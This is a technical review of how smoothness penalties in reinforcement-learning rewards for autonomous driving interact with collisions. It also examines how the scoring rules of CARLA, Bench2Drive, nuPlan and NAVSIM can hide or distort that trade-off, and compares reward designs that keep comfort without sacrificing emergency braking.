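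The other case comes from the later comparison of whole rewards, whose main system also multiplied factors for speed, lane position, heading and stability. Adding these factors raised average route completion from 48% to 57% and collisions from 0.10 to 0.20 per route. This resembles the joint pattern, but the speed factor is a more likely cause than the one that penalises swaying, since a car that hardly moves rarely crashes. The version without the factors was also trained only once, and the difference in collisions is smaller than the variation between runs of the full system.

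Both cases show that a joint rise does not necessarily come from a smoothness penalty, since anything that makes a hesitant car drive further can produce one.

Other ablations come closer to isolating a smoothness term but do not measure both outcomes:

- *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) trained a policy with safety rewards alone, then added rewards for progress and finally for comfort. Its combined score rose from 72.0 to 85.3. Comfort is part of that score, so the comfort rewards could have raised it without any change in collisions or progress.
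- *Driving is a Game* (2025) varied the weights of progress, comfort and distance to other road users in a planner's reward. Overall performance changed little, and removing the progress term did the most harm.
- In an early study of robots in crowded spaces, *Collision-Free Robot Navigation in Crowded Environments* (2024), removing a penalty on changes to the robot's short-term targets affected success only slightly, though it mattered for smoothness. With the full reward, the robot failed in 13% to 32% of tests, so there was room for a larger effect.
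- Hsu and colleagues, in their early work on miniature racing cars, compared a reward penalty on the steering angle with smoothing in the policy's training loss. They used lap time and completion rate, which do not separate crashes from other failures.

Sisask and colleagues use a training method that would suit the missing test. They assign each simulated driver a random comfort weight between 0 and 0.01 and give the policy that weight as an input, so a single trained policy can put a lot of weight on comfort or none. Researchers could vary the weight, keep every other input fixed, and count arrivals, collisions and blocked cars. This would not be a standard weight sweep, which trains a separate policy for each weight, but it would avoid random differences between training runs.

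To isolate the effect of comfort penalties on collisions, an experiment would have to vary them separately from everything else. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) also adjusts driving style through preferences, but its comfort objective combines a constant bonus of 1.2 with penalties on abrupt steering, uneven throttle, sudden speed changes, changes in acceleration, and jerk. Changing the preference for comfort would change the influence of all of these at once, so any effect on collisions could come from the bonus as easily as from the jerk penalty.

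## How do benchmark scores show or hide the trade-off?

A benchmark that combines progress and collisions in one number can give a higher score to a car that crashes more if it also drives further. The main benchmarks give comfort little or no weight, so their headline scores are a poor measure of what a smoothness penalty has achieved. The separate figures behind the total are more informative but can also be misleading, because collisions per route go up when a car simply gets further, and a car that stands still is rated as smooth.

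### The scoring rules

| Benchmark | Progress | One collision with a vehicle | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA leaderboard 2.0 | Route completion, 0 to 100 | Multiplies the score by 0.6 | No effect |
| CARLA leaderboard 2.1 | Route completion, 0 to 100 | Divides the score by 1.7 | No effect |
| Bench2Drive | Route completion, 0 to 100 | Multiplies the score by 0.6 | Separate score |
| nuPlan | 5/16 of a weighted average | Reduces the score to zero if the car is at fault | 2/16 of the average |
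| NAVSIM v2 | 5/16 of a weighted average | Can reduce the score to zero | 4/16 of the average |

The CARLA leaderboard ranks driving programs by their driving score. The score for each route is the route completion $R$ multiplied by an infraction penalty $P$, and the final score is the average over all routes. In the older versions, $P$ starts at 1 and every infraction multiplies it by a fixed factor. The factors are 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for a stop sign. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* and *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* give the same factors.

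The newest version, 2.1, did change the formula. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty is now

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$. The coefficient $c_j$ is 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle, 0.6 for a fixed object, 0.4 for a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. The change makes almost no difference to the first collision but a large one to later ones. For a car that completes its route:

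| Vehicles hit | Score under 2.0 | Score under 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 58.8 |
| 2 | 36 | 41.7 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 22.2 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 12.5 |

CARLA announced the new version for March 2025 and explained that participants had learned to score higher by ending a run early. Suppose a car would hit ten evenly spaced vehicles if it drove its whole route. It scores 7.2 under the old rule if it stops for good after the second collision, at 20% of the route, but only 0.6 if it finishes. It scores 8.3 under the new rule if it stops at the same point and 12.5 if it finishes.

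Stopping early can still raise the expected score when the danger lies near the end of the route. A car that has completed 80% of its route without an infraction keeps 80 points by stopping. Driving on gives it 100 points if it finishes without an infraction and 58.8 if it hits a vehicle. Stopping has the higher expected score once the chance of a collision exceeds 49%, compared with 50% under the old rule.

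Versions 2.0 and 2.1 also check the car's speed after each quarter of the route and penalise it for driving much slower than the traffic around it. A car that creeps along the whole route without touching anything can score as low as 24 under version 2.0 and 38 under version 2.1. A car that keeps up with traffic and hits one vehicle scores about 60 under either version. The driving score can therefore discourage a car from slowing early to avoid braking hard.

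Neither version of the CARLA driving score measures comfort. Jaeger and colleagues changed their policy's action distribution so that it could no longer concentrate on extremes such as full throttle and full braking. The driving score was 41 with or without the change, and they point out that the score would not reflect an improvement in comfort. They also note that CARLA counts a collision against the car when another vehicle hits it from behind. Needless hard braking can therefore lower the score, but only if it leads to a collision.

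Bench2Drive is a set of 220 test routes in CARLA, each about 150 metres long according to *Judge, Then Drive* (2026). It keeps the older multiplying rule but drops the penalty for slow driving and reports speed separately as "efficiency". *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* explains that efficiency compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic at 20 points along the route. Bench2Drive also reports a comfort score and a success rate, which is the share of routes completed without an infraction. Comfort affects neither the success rate nor the driving score, which *Judge, Then Drive* treats as the two primary measures.

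Some researchers run the Bench2Drive routes with the slow-driving penalty left in. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) notes that the same model then gets a lower driving score, so two published Bench2Drive scores may not be comparable.

On Bench2Drive, a car that stops after 80% of a route scores 80, while one that finishes after hitting a vehicle scores 60. *SimLingo* (2025) states that stopping early has no advantage on this benchmark because the routes are short. Short routes leave less room for many collisions, but one collision can be enough to make stopping early score higher.

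### Comfort in nuPlan and NAVSIM

Each nuPlan test scene lasts 15 seconds. Jaeger and colleagues give the score as a weighted average multiplied by several pass-or-fail factors:

$$\text{score} = M \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 5\,\text{progress} + 4\,\text{speed limit} + 2\,\text{comfort}}{16}$$

TTC stands for time to collision. The multiplier $M$ covers at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and failing to make progress. Without the progress factor, a stationary car could earn full marks for time to collision, speed limit and comfort, a total of 69 points out of 100.

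Crossing a comfort bound takes at most 12.5 points off a car's score, while causing a crash reduces the score to zero. If the driving is otherwise perfect, braking hard raises the expected score when it removes a crash risk of more than 12.5%. That threshold is high for a score meant to measure safe driving, although few people would train a policy on the score alone.

NAVSIM scores the path that a program plans for the next few seconds, without letting the car drive through the scene. Comfort made up 2/12 of the weighted average in the first version. In the second, two comfort terms together make up 4/16, according to the formulas in *CAR-VLA* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026). A plan that fails both loses up to 25 points, so the corresponding threshold is a crash risk of 25%.

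The second version also gives the program full marks on a component if the human driver recorded in the scene failed it. In an emergency, a plan with hard braking therefore loses nothing on comfort if the human driver also failed the comfort test. This exception does not help if the human driver saw the danger early and braked gently, while the program detected it late and had to brake hard.

### A higher score with more crashes

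Suppose two agents drive the same 1 km routes under the older CARLA rule. Agent A completes 60% of the distance on average and hits one vehicle on 10% of its routes. Agent B completes 80% and hits one vehicle on 30%. If crashes are equally likely on long and short runs, the scores are

$$A: 60 \times (0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.6) = 57.6 \qquad\qquad B: 80 \times (0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.6) = 70.4$$

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
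|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 57.6 | 70.4 |
| Collisions per route | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Collisions per kilometre | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Agent B scores almost 13 points more than agent A, although it crashes more than twice as often per kilometre. Agent B would still match agent A's score if it crashed on 70% of its routes, or 0.88 times per kilometre. The new formula barely changes the comparison, giving agent A 57.5 and agent B 70.1. If agent B were agent A retrained with a smoothness penalty, someone reading only the driving score would conclude that the penalty had worked.

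The score also depends on which routes the crashes fall on. With at most one vehicle collision per route, the average is

$$\text{score} = \bar R - 0.4\,q\,R_c$$

where $\bar R$ is average route completion, $q$ is the share of routes with a crash, and $R_c$ is average completion on those routes. If agent B always finishes the routes on which it crashes, its score is 68. If it completes only 40% of them, its score is 75.2, even though its overall completion and its number of crashes are the same. A crash takes away 40% of the points that the car earns on a route, so it costs less on a route where the car earns little.

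In real results, the driving score can also fall even as collisions become less frequent. Jaeger and colleagues gave their policy a wider view of the traffic and showed it the planned route only at junctions. Vehicle collisions fell from 1.41 to 0.91, presumably per kilometre, which is the leaderboard's unit. But the driving score fell from 41 to 31, because the car now took wrong turns and average route completion dropped from 94% to 63%. Jaeger and colleagues kept the change despite the lower score, and recovered much of the lost completion by training for longer with larger batches.

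### More crashes at the same risk

Collisions per route have the opposite fault, because they can rise just because the car drives farther. Suppose a car averages 0.2 collisions per kilometre wherever it drives. If it completes half of a 1 km route on average, it averages 0.1 collisions per route. If it learns to complete the whole route, it averages 0.2, even though each kilometre is as dangerous as before.

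A smoothness penalty can help a car get further along its route. A researcher who counts crashes per route could then blame the penalty for collisions that come only from the extra distance.

Hu and colleagues report collisions per route and per kilometre for their system on the 220 Bench2Drive routes. Collisions fell from 117 to 97, or 17%, but the car also drove about a fifth further, so collisions per kilometre fell by 31%. Almost half of the improvement is therefore missing from the count per route.

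Dividing collisions by distance can still mislead, because danger is rarely spread evenly along a test route. Suppose the only hazard on a one-kilometre route is a car that pulls out after 600 metres, and every policy that reaches it hits it one time in five. A policy that always gets stuck at 500 metres has no collisions, while one that finishes the route has 0.2 per kilometre, although it is no worse at avoiding the hazard. To compare how well policies avoid the hazard, a researcher would have to count how often each car reaches it as well as how often it crashes there.

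### When a crash ends the route

On the CARLA leaderboard, a collision lowers the car's score but does not end the route. The route ends early if the car strays more than 30 metres from it, stays blocked for 180 seconds or runs out of time. Many reinforcement learning experiments stop at the first collision, so route completion partly measures safety in those experiments.

Take a car that would always finish a 1 km route if it did not crash, and whose collisions occur at random at a constant rate $\lambda$ per kilometre. If a crash ends the route, average completion is $(1 - e^{-\lambda})/\lambda$. The table shows the difference for two collision rates, with the older CARLA factor of 0.6:

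| Collisions per kilometre | After a crash | Route completion | Collisions per route | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Car drives on | 100% | 0.20 | 92 |
| 0.2 | Route ends | 91% | 0.18 | 87 |
| 1.0 | Car drives on | 100% | 1.00 | 67 |
| 1.0 | Route ends | 63% | 0.63 | 53 |

When a route ends at a crash, the collision lowers the driving score twice, through the 0.6 factor and through the lost distance. A rise in completion may then mean only that the car crashes less. A penalty that keeps the car moving but also causes crashes may raise completion only a little, because each extra crash cuts a route short.

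*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind. It counts route completion only up to a collision, and each collision also multiplies the score by 0.6. In the paper's emergency-braking test, the car follows another vehicle that may brake without warning. The paper's best system has an average driving score of 79 out of 100 and an average infraction penalty of 0.84. Any route with a crash has a penalty of 0.6 or less, so the system could have crashed on as many as 40% of the routes, which would be hard to guess from the driving score alone.

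### Evasions that a real car could not make

A simulated collision rate also depends on what the simulator allows a car to do. *Comfort by Construction* reports that the jerk of policies without limits peaked at about 46 times the limit for aggressive human driving. It argues that such policies avoid collisions through last-second manoeuvres, so a low collision rate partly measures how permissive the simulator is.

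Lag in a car's response can add several metres to its stopping distance. A car travelling at 15 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² with no lag stops in 14 metres. With the 0.2-second delay and 0.5-second time constant that Lin and colleagues use to model a petrol car, it needs almost 24 metres. The first car would stop before reaching an obstacle 15 metres ahead, but the second would hit it at about 40 km/h. With their time constant of 0.1 seconds for a hybrid, the stopping distance is about 19 metres. Both models describe ordinary car-following, and emergency brakes may respond faster.

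A simulator that allows physically impossible manoeuvres can make smoothing look more dangerous than it is. If an unpenalised policy relies on such manoeuvres to avoid collisions and a smoothness penalty removes them, the simulator will record more collisions, even though a real car would have had those collisions with either policy. This could explain part of the rise in collisions when the researchers limited the car's motion in *Comfort by Construction*. It cannot explain the further rise when they tightened the limits from the extremes of human driving to normal driving, because human drivers do make manoeuvres that only the tighter limits rule out.

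Other parts of a simulator affect the collision score. Jaeger and colleagues tested the recorded paths of human drivers in nuPlan. The no-collision score was 98.8 out of 100 with the standard controller, which turns a path into acceleration and steering, and 99.8 when the simulator moved the car exactly along the path. When simulated drivers replaced the recorded traffic, the score fell to about 86 with either method, probably because the other cars no longer moved as they had around the human driver. The differences between learned policies are often smaller than this drop.

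### Standing still looks smooth

A stationary car has no acceleration, jerk or turning rate, so if a comfort score covers the whole run, time spent standing still counts as perfectly comfortable driving.

A car can improve its Bench2Drive comfort score by standing still, under either of two definitions of the score. *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines it as the share of drive segments that stay within limits on acceleration, jerk, turning rate and the change in turning rate. *SimLingo* describes it as a test of whether the averages over the whole route are within the limits.

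Suppose a car drives jerkily for 20 seconds, breaking a comfort limit in every segment, and is then stuck for 180 seconds until CARLA ends the route. If each segment covers the same amount of time, 90% of them count as comfortable. A car that finishes its route in 30 seconds and stays within the limits for 80% of that time scores only 80%. If each segment covered the same distance instead, the stuck car would score zero.

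*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) measured the effect on eight driving programs over the 220 routes. With the usual comfort score, programs with higher driving scores tended to be less comfortable (r = −0.73, p = 0.04), which made harsh driving look necessary to do well. Dividing each run by distance instead of time weakened the correlation to −0.42, and it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.31).

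Even the weaker correlation may come from speed. Programs that stalled or crawled didn't finish their routes, and faster programs had much higher driving scores (r = 0.85). Faster driving also tends to be less comfortable. At matched speeds, the researchers found no sign of a strong trade-off between comfort and driving score, though they caution that eight programs are too few to rule out a weaker one.

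The usual comfort score can therefore create the appearance of a trade-off. It could also make a smoothness penalty look more effective than it is. If the penalty makes a car wait longer before setting off, the car will score as smoother even if it drives no differently once moving. Hu and colleagues avoid this by measuring smoothness only while the car is moving.

### What component scores reveal

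Chen and colleagues provide a clear example of a change that a total score nearly hides. Their model plans a path from camera images. They first trained it to imitate recorded driving, then continued with reinforcement learning and added one part of the reward at a time. These are the NAVSIM v2 results:

| Training | Progress | No collision | Stays on road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 86.3 | 98.6 | 96.6 | 88.5 |
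| Driving reward | 93.5 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 87.2 |
| Driving and geometry rewards | 88.2 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| Driving, geometry and reasoning rewards | 89.0 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 90.3 |

With the driving reward alone, the total fell by only 1.3 points, but progress improved greatly while safety got worse. The no-collision score fell from 98.6 to 97.1, so its shortfall from a perfect score more than doubled, from 1.4 to 2.9 points.

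A rough calculation from the averages suggests that the extra progress added about two points to the total and the extra collisions removed a little over one. The total would therefore have risen by nearly a point if the car had stayed on the road as reliably as before and the other components had not changed.

A smoothness term did not cause this change. The driving reward was the score from the first version of NAVSIM, which includes comfort but gives more weight to progress than the second version does. Both comfort scores fell slightly, from 98.3 to 97.9 and from 86.0 to 84.7, so the planned paths had not become smoother. More likely, the model learned to plan longer paths and took more risks to do so. The geometry reward, which concerns where the planned path ends, reversed most of the safety loss and most of the progress gain.

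Component scores can also show that comfort improved with little or no increase in collisions. Jaeger and colleagues trained a second policy for nuPlan with a reward that adds progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort in the same proportions as the benchmark. In recorded traffic, this policy scored 97.1 for comfort, compared with 89.1 for their original policy. Its progress score was also higher, at 96.1 compared with 94.4, and its no-collision score was nearly the same, at 97.2 compared with 97.4. With simulated drivers, both policies had a no-collision score of 97.1.

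The second policy also had twice as much training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the comfort term. nuPlan mostly contains everyday driving, which seldom requires emergency braking, so a policy that had become worse at it could still score almost as well.

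## Can a better design keep the smoothness without the crashes?

A better design can probably keep at least some of the smoothness without the crashes. Several designs reduce the penalty for braking hard in an emergency while still discouraging needless jerks. The most convincing in theory allows the policy only gentle manoeuvres and leaves emergency braking to a separate safety system, so the policy cannot gain reward by not braking. The evidence for these designs is weaker than the arguments for them, because most of the researchers who tested them changed several things at once or did not measure smoothness.

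| Design | Why hard braking loses less reward | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply progress by a comfort factor | A braking car makes little progress, so it has little to lose | The penalty may outlast the stop |
| Rank comfort below safety | Comfort gets a small weight, or only breaks ties | A weighted sum only approximates a ranking |
| Limit collisions with a constraint | The weight on collisions rises until they are rare enough | The trained policy may still exceed the limit |
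| Suspend the penalty in danger | The penalty disappears when a collision is near | The policy may learn to brake late |
| Change the weight | The designer can lower it early in training or in risky traffic | Whatever weight remains still discourages hard braking |
| Limit the policy and add an emergency system | The policy does not decide whether to brake hard | The emergency system may miss hazards or slow the car |

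### A comfort factor on progress

The reward that Jaeger and colleagues use has one main positive term, progress along the route:

$$r_t = \text{progress}_t \times p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n - T$$

Progress is the percentage of the route that the car covers in one step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. Each factor $p$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the progress reward when the car breaks a soft rule, which is one it may break to avoid a crash, such as the speed limit or a comfort bound. A collision ends the episode and subtracts $T = 1$. The comfort factor never reaches zero, because an untrained policy inevitably drives jerkily and would otherwise earn nothing.

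If the comfort factor applied only during the stop, it would reduce the reward only slightly. Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s on one of the 1 km training routes, where every ten metres earns one point. Braking at 8 m/s², it stops in about six metres, which earn 0.6 points. If the braking starts suddenly enough to break both jerk bounds, the comfort factor removes a sixth of that, or 0.1 points. A crash loses about 11 points: one for the collision penalty and about 10 for future progress, given the paper's discount factor of 0.99 per step. If we ignore the time lost by stopping, hard braking would be worthwhile once the chance of crashing otherwise reached about 1%.

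But in CARLA the comfort factor applies for 50 seconds. Jaeger and colleagues explain that extending a soft penalty can make it stronger, or penalise what a car does while it is stationary. At ten steps per second, a reward 50 seconds away is discounted to less than 1% of its value, so the penalty covers almost all the future progress that affects the policy. The car loses a sixth of about 10 points, or 1.7, which raises the break-even crash probability to 15%, even on a long route, and removes most of the advantage of multiplying.

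The penalty also does little to prevent a second jerk. In nuPlan it lasts until the end of the episode, so a car that has broken a jerk bound once isn't penalized further for breaking it again.

The nuPlan version has another feature that favours hard braking. Jaeger and colleagues found that policies drove aggressively for short-term progress, so they added a constant bonus for every step before the episode ends. The bonus makes up 60% of the obtainable reward, and the comfort factor does not affect it. Breaking two comfort bounds then loses a sixth of the other 40%, or about 7% of the total, while a crash forfeits all future reward. Braking that hard to avoid a crash therefore increases expected reward when the crash probability is above about 7%.

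The new system drove well on 36 CARLA routes, with a driving score of 64. Roach, an earlier reinforcement learning system whose reward sums many terms, scored 22, and a rule-based planner with extra information about the test scenarios scored 73. The new system had 0.36 vehicle collisions, presumably per kilometre, compared with 2.42 for Roach.

The comfort factor may have contributed little to this. More data and larger training batches raised the score from 31 to 64 with the same kind of reward. With small batches, the new reward scored lower than Roach's (21 versus 34). Jaeger and colleagues did not report results without the comfort factor.

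The factor also did not guarantee comfort. In nuPlan, the policy still broke a comfort bound in about 11% of scenes. Jaeger and colleagues warn that the wide bounds they used in CARLA might allow driving that would be uncomfortable in a real car.

The reward for their second nuPlan policy adds comfort to progress instead of multiplying the two. This policy drove more smoothly and had a similar collision score. Yet they advise against that reward in general, because a car can earn much of it by standing still, and it led to worse driving in preliminary CARLA tests. It worked in nuPlan because the car starts each scene at the human driver's speed, and recorded traffic may run into it if it stops.

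### Comfort ranked below safety

In a strict ranking, comfort would matter only when two actions were equally safe. Abouelazm and colleagues start from this idea and arrange their objectives in levels, with collisions at the top and comfort at the bottom. But they add the levels together, giving each level 0.25 times the weight of the one above it, so a large enough gain in comfort can still outweigh a small increase in risk.

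With these weights, the comfort term should seldom discourage braking. Braking at 6 m/s² reduces the reward by about 0.016 per step through the acceleration part of the comfort term. Slowing from the top speed of 6 m/s to 3 m/s reduces the progress reward by 0.5 per step, about 30 times as much. If a policy trained with this reward brakes too little, the progress term is a more likely cause than the comfort term.

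The more important addition is a risk term, which can subtract up to 1 per step and gives the policy a reason to brake before a collision happens. One part penalises the car for coming within fixed distances of other road users. Another part depends on speed. When the car is following another, this part uses the gap needed to avoid a collision if the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² while the car behind accelerates at 6 m/s² for 0.3 seconds and then brakes at only 4 m/s². At 5 m/s, that gap is about six metres. Braking at 4 m/s² is just inside nuPlan's comfort bound, so the risk term encourages the car to leave enough room for a fairly gentle stop.

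Abouelazm and colleagues trained policies with three versions of the reward and tested them at CARLA intersections without traffic lights:

| Traffic | Reward | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | Rules and progress | 34.2% | 42.5% | 23.2% |
| Lightest | Driving style and comfort added | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% |
| Lightest | Risk added as well | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% |
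| Densest | Rules and progress | 21.2% | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| Densest | Driving style and comfort added | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| Densest | Risk added as well | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

The risk term accounts for most of the improvement in safety. It lowered the collision rate by an average of 21 percentage points across the three traffic densities tested. It also made cars leave the road more often, perhaps because they were avoiding other vehicles.

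In the densest traffic, adding driving-style and comfort terms to the reward raised arrivals by 15 percentage points. Collisions rose too, but by less than one percentage point. Both can rise when fewer runs end in lane departures, which a smoothness penalty might cause. The driving-style terms are a more obvious reason for the cars to stay on the road, though, because they reward staying near the lane centre and keeping to a target speed, and they have four times the weight of comfort.

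Abouelazm and colleagues did not measure jerk or changes in commands, so their experiment cannot show whether ranking preserves smoothness. Even the best policy crashed in about a fifth of episodes in the lightest traffic.

### Safety as a constraint

A designer can also take safety out of the sum altogether. Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, did this for a car that has to cross or merge at intersections where obstacles hide some of the traffic. Before the car acts, a rule-based check simulates the worst case up to the next decision. It assumes that:

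- a hidden car is approaching at top speed from the nearest point out of view;
- the sensors have misjudged the distance and speed of visible cars, and those on crossing lanes are accelerating;
- the car in front is braking hard.

An action passes the safety check if, after taking it, the car could still stop half a metre short of the crossing traffic or get through with half a second to spare. If the policy's choice fails, the safety system substitutes an emergency manoeuvre. Safety therefore ranks above comfort and speed, which can influence only the choice among actions that pass.

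No policy crashed in the 30 test scenarios, but a policy with a true collision rate of almost 10% could also complete 30 scenarios without a crash. The check itself is a stronger argument for the method, although its guarantee holds only if real traffic stays within the worst case it assumes.

Newer methods learn the constraint instead of checking each action. They maximise the expected return on condition that an expected cost, such as the number of collisions, stays below a limit $d$. During training, the policy maximises

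$$\text{return} - \lambda\,(\text{cost} - d)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a penalty weight that adjusts itself, rising while the cost is above the limit and falling while it is below. Suppose a hard stop loses 0.45 in smoothness reward and a crash has a cost of 10. Counting nothing else, braking hard is worthwhile when it prevents a crash with a probability above 4.5% if $\lambda$ is 1, or above 0.45% if $\lambda$ is 10. If collisions are too common, training therefore lowers the threshold for hard braking. Once they fall below the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks and the policy can accept more risk in exchange for comfort.

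*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) tested such methods in SMARTS, a driving simulator in which other vehicles react to the car. The car earned reward for distance covered and for reaching its goal. Colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side each counted as 10 toward a safety limit of 0.01 per episode, which allowed one such event in 1,000 episodes.

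Their own method, COX-Q, changes how the policy explores when an action that promises more reward would also increase the cost. These are its results from 2,000 test runs in each scenario:

| Scenario | Collisions | Left the road | Events per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 99 | 4 | 51.5 |
| Intersection | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| T-junction | 21 | 0 | 10.5 |

The policies exceeded the limit by a factor of 7 to about 50. Li and colleagues had set it close to zero so that training would keep reducing the cost, and in the overtaking scenario other cars could change lanes instantly without warning. Even so, setting a limit in training does not guarantee that the trained policy will meet it. One competing method had 97 collisions when overtaking, almost the same number as COX-Q, but it ran out of time in 887 runs, compared with none for COX-Q. Li and colleagues trained each method only once,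 so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The reward had no comfort term, so it is unclear how well a constraint would protect emergency braking from a smoothness penalty. The 2026 work on risk-aware overtaking does combine a smoothness reward with a separate limit on collisions.

Li and colleagues also tried penalising collisions more heavily than other events. Some policies then learned to drive off the road, which carried a smaller penalty, instead of avoiding the collision. This was worst when avoiding the collision took a long series of correct actions. They give no figures for this, but smoothness penalties could cause a similar problem. If a reward penalises hard braking much more than swerving, a policy may learn to swerve when it should brake.

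### Suspending the penalty when a crash is near

A smoothness penalty could shrink as danger increases. If $\tau$ is the time to collision, the designer could replace the fixed weight $w_s$ with

$$w(\tau) = w_s \cdot \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\tau - \tau_1}{\tau_2 - \tau_1}\right)\right)$$

The penalty applies in full above $\tau_2$ and not at all below $\tau_1$. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s, $\tau_1$ could be 2.3 seconds, the shortest time that allows a comfortable stop, and $\tau_2$ slightly more. The 2017 braking system works similarly because its penalty grows with the squared distance to a pedestrian, so the penalty is small when the pedestrian is close.

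Suspending the jerk penalty during danger can remove the policy's incentive to brake early. In the merging reward of Lin and colleagues, at its highest jerk weight, an early, gentle stop at 2.25 m/s² incurs a total penalty of 0.225 for applying and releasing the brakes. A late stop at 4.5 m/s² incurs no penalty for applying them during the suspension, but 0.225 for releasing them after the danger has passed. The two stops therefore incur the same penalty. If the suspension also covers the release, the late stop incurs no jerk penalty.

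A separate penalty for getting too close can restore the incentive. Jaeger and colleagues use one that halves the progress reward. This reduction is three times as large as the one for breaking two comfort bounds, and it lasts equally long. A hard stop that prevents such a close approach therefore earns more reward, even if there would have been no crash.

Evidence on danger penalties is mixed. Li and colleagues added penalties based on time to collision and similar measures. The policies learned faster at first but ended up worse than those trained with penalties for actual collisions and driving violations, perhaps because each measure covers only certain kinds of danger. Abouelazm and colleagues found that their risk term greatly reduced collisions. The findings may be compatible, since the policies in the second study still crashed often and may have been at the early stage of learning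 where such penalties help. Neither group tested a smoothness penalty that switches off in danger. A direct test would train the same policy with a constant smoothness penalty and with one that switches off, then compare jerk, collisions and how early the car brakes.

Suspending the penalty could help with false alarms. In a simulator, the reward can depend on where objects really are, even if the policy receives only imperfect sensor readings. The penalty would then apply when the car brakes for nonexistent debris, but not when it brakes for a real child. To learn the difference, the policy would have to encounter false detections in training.

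Time to collision does not cover every emergency. A child standing at the kerb is not on a collision course until the child starts to move, so a car that brakes hard in anticipation would still receive the full penalty.

Another approach is to penalise only the kinds of abruptness that are rarely useful. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* includes an "aggressiveness" objective that rewards strong acceleration and fast turning but penalises rapid switching between speeding up and slowing down. At ten steps per second, a car that switches at every step triggers such a penalty ten times a second, while a car that coasts, stops hard and pulls away again switches from slowing down to speeding up only once. Penalising only rapid switching therefore removes most of the conflict with emergency braking, but it would not discourage a single needless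 hard stop, and those stops cause injuries.

### Changing the weight

Saleem and Kim raised the smoothness weight in five stages, from 0.10 to 0.30, as routes became longer. With the full schedule, the car reached its goal in 99% of test episodes. When they held the reward at its final settings throughout training, success fell to 72%.

The smoothness weight was only a small part of this change. The weight for following the route rose from 0.2 to 1, the weight for traffic rules rose from 0 to 1, and the weight for progress fell from 1 to 0.75. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the streets had no other traffic.

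The schedule is also unlikely to have helped by making emergency braking more attractive. Even the final penalty for a hard stop is tiny compared with the reward lost in a crash, which includes 1,300 points for reaching the goal on a 125-metre route in the final stage.

A schedule also fixes the final weight before anyone knows how the trained policy will behave. Designers can instead give the policy the weight as an input and vary it at random during training. A single policy can then cover many trade-offs, and the designers can measure the results before choosing a weight. Ideally, those results would trace out the Pareto front, the set of results in which neither comfort nor the collision rate can improve without worsening the other.

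The multi-objective system's input includes weights for aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency, but its reward for avoiding collisions does not depend on them. As the comfort weight rose from 0 to 1, average jerk fell significantly, and so did speed. In one right turn, the car averaged about 2 m/s with all the weight on comfort and reached 4.1 m/s with all of it on speed. Part of the slowing may come from the constant bonus in the comfort objective, since the car collects it for longer on a slower trip.

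The published collision rates are averages over 540 combinations of weights, so they do not show whether a higher comfort weight led to more crashes. That matters if passengers can set the weight themselves, because choosing a smoother ride may also change how readily the car brakes in an emergency.

Self-play systems, in which copies of one policy control all the cars, use the same method on a larger scale. Sisask and colleagues varied the comfort weight from driver to driver in 2026, and GIGAFLOW, a 2025 system, randomised the weights of its reward terms. According to Jaeger and colleagues, someone then has to find the weights at which GIGAFLOW drives well, and learning so many driving styles may require more data. GIGAFLOW trained on a trillion samples and scored 93.8 on nuPlan with simulated drivers, while Jaeger and colleagues' second nuPlan policy trained on a billion and scored 93.1.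 The two needed similar amounts of computing because GIGAFLOW's simulator is much faster.

### Hard limits and an emergency range

A penalty allows the policy to break a comfort bound whenever the expected benefit is greater than the loss, and its effect depends on the other reward terms, the discount factor and luck in training. A hard limit has the advantage that it always holds, but some emergencies require a manoeuvre outside it. The jerk limit in Tempe ruled out full braking in the time that remained, and hard limits increased collisions in *Comfort by Construction*.

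Jaeger and colleagues' nuPlan policy cannot command braking above 3.2 m/s², a limit based on human driving and lower than nuPlan's comfort bound of 4.05 m/s². At that limit, the car would need 35 metres to stop from 15 m/s, compared with 14 metres if it braked at 8 m/s². The policy still had a better no-collision score than any purely imitation-based planner in the comparison. But nuPlan's scenes seldom require hard braking, so the score does not show that such a limit would be safe on a street where a child might run out.

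A designer can also limit how often the commands change instead of how much. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the policy chooses a new acceleration and steering rate only every 0.25 seconds, to prevent oscillation. It can still switch from coasting to braking at 6.5 m/s² in a single step. The drawback is a slower response, since a car moving at 15 m/s can travel almost four metres before the policy can choose to brake.

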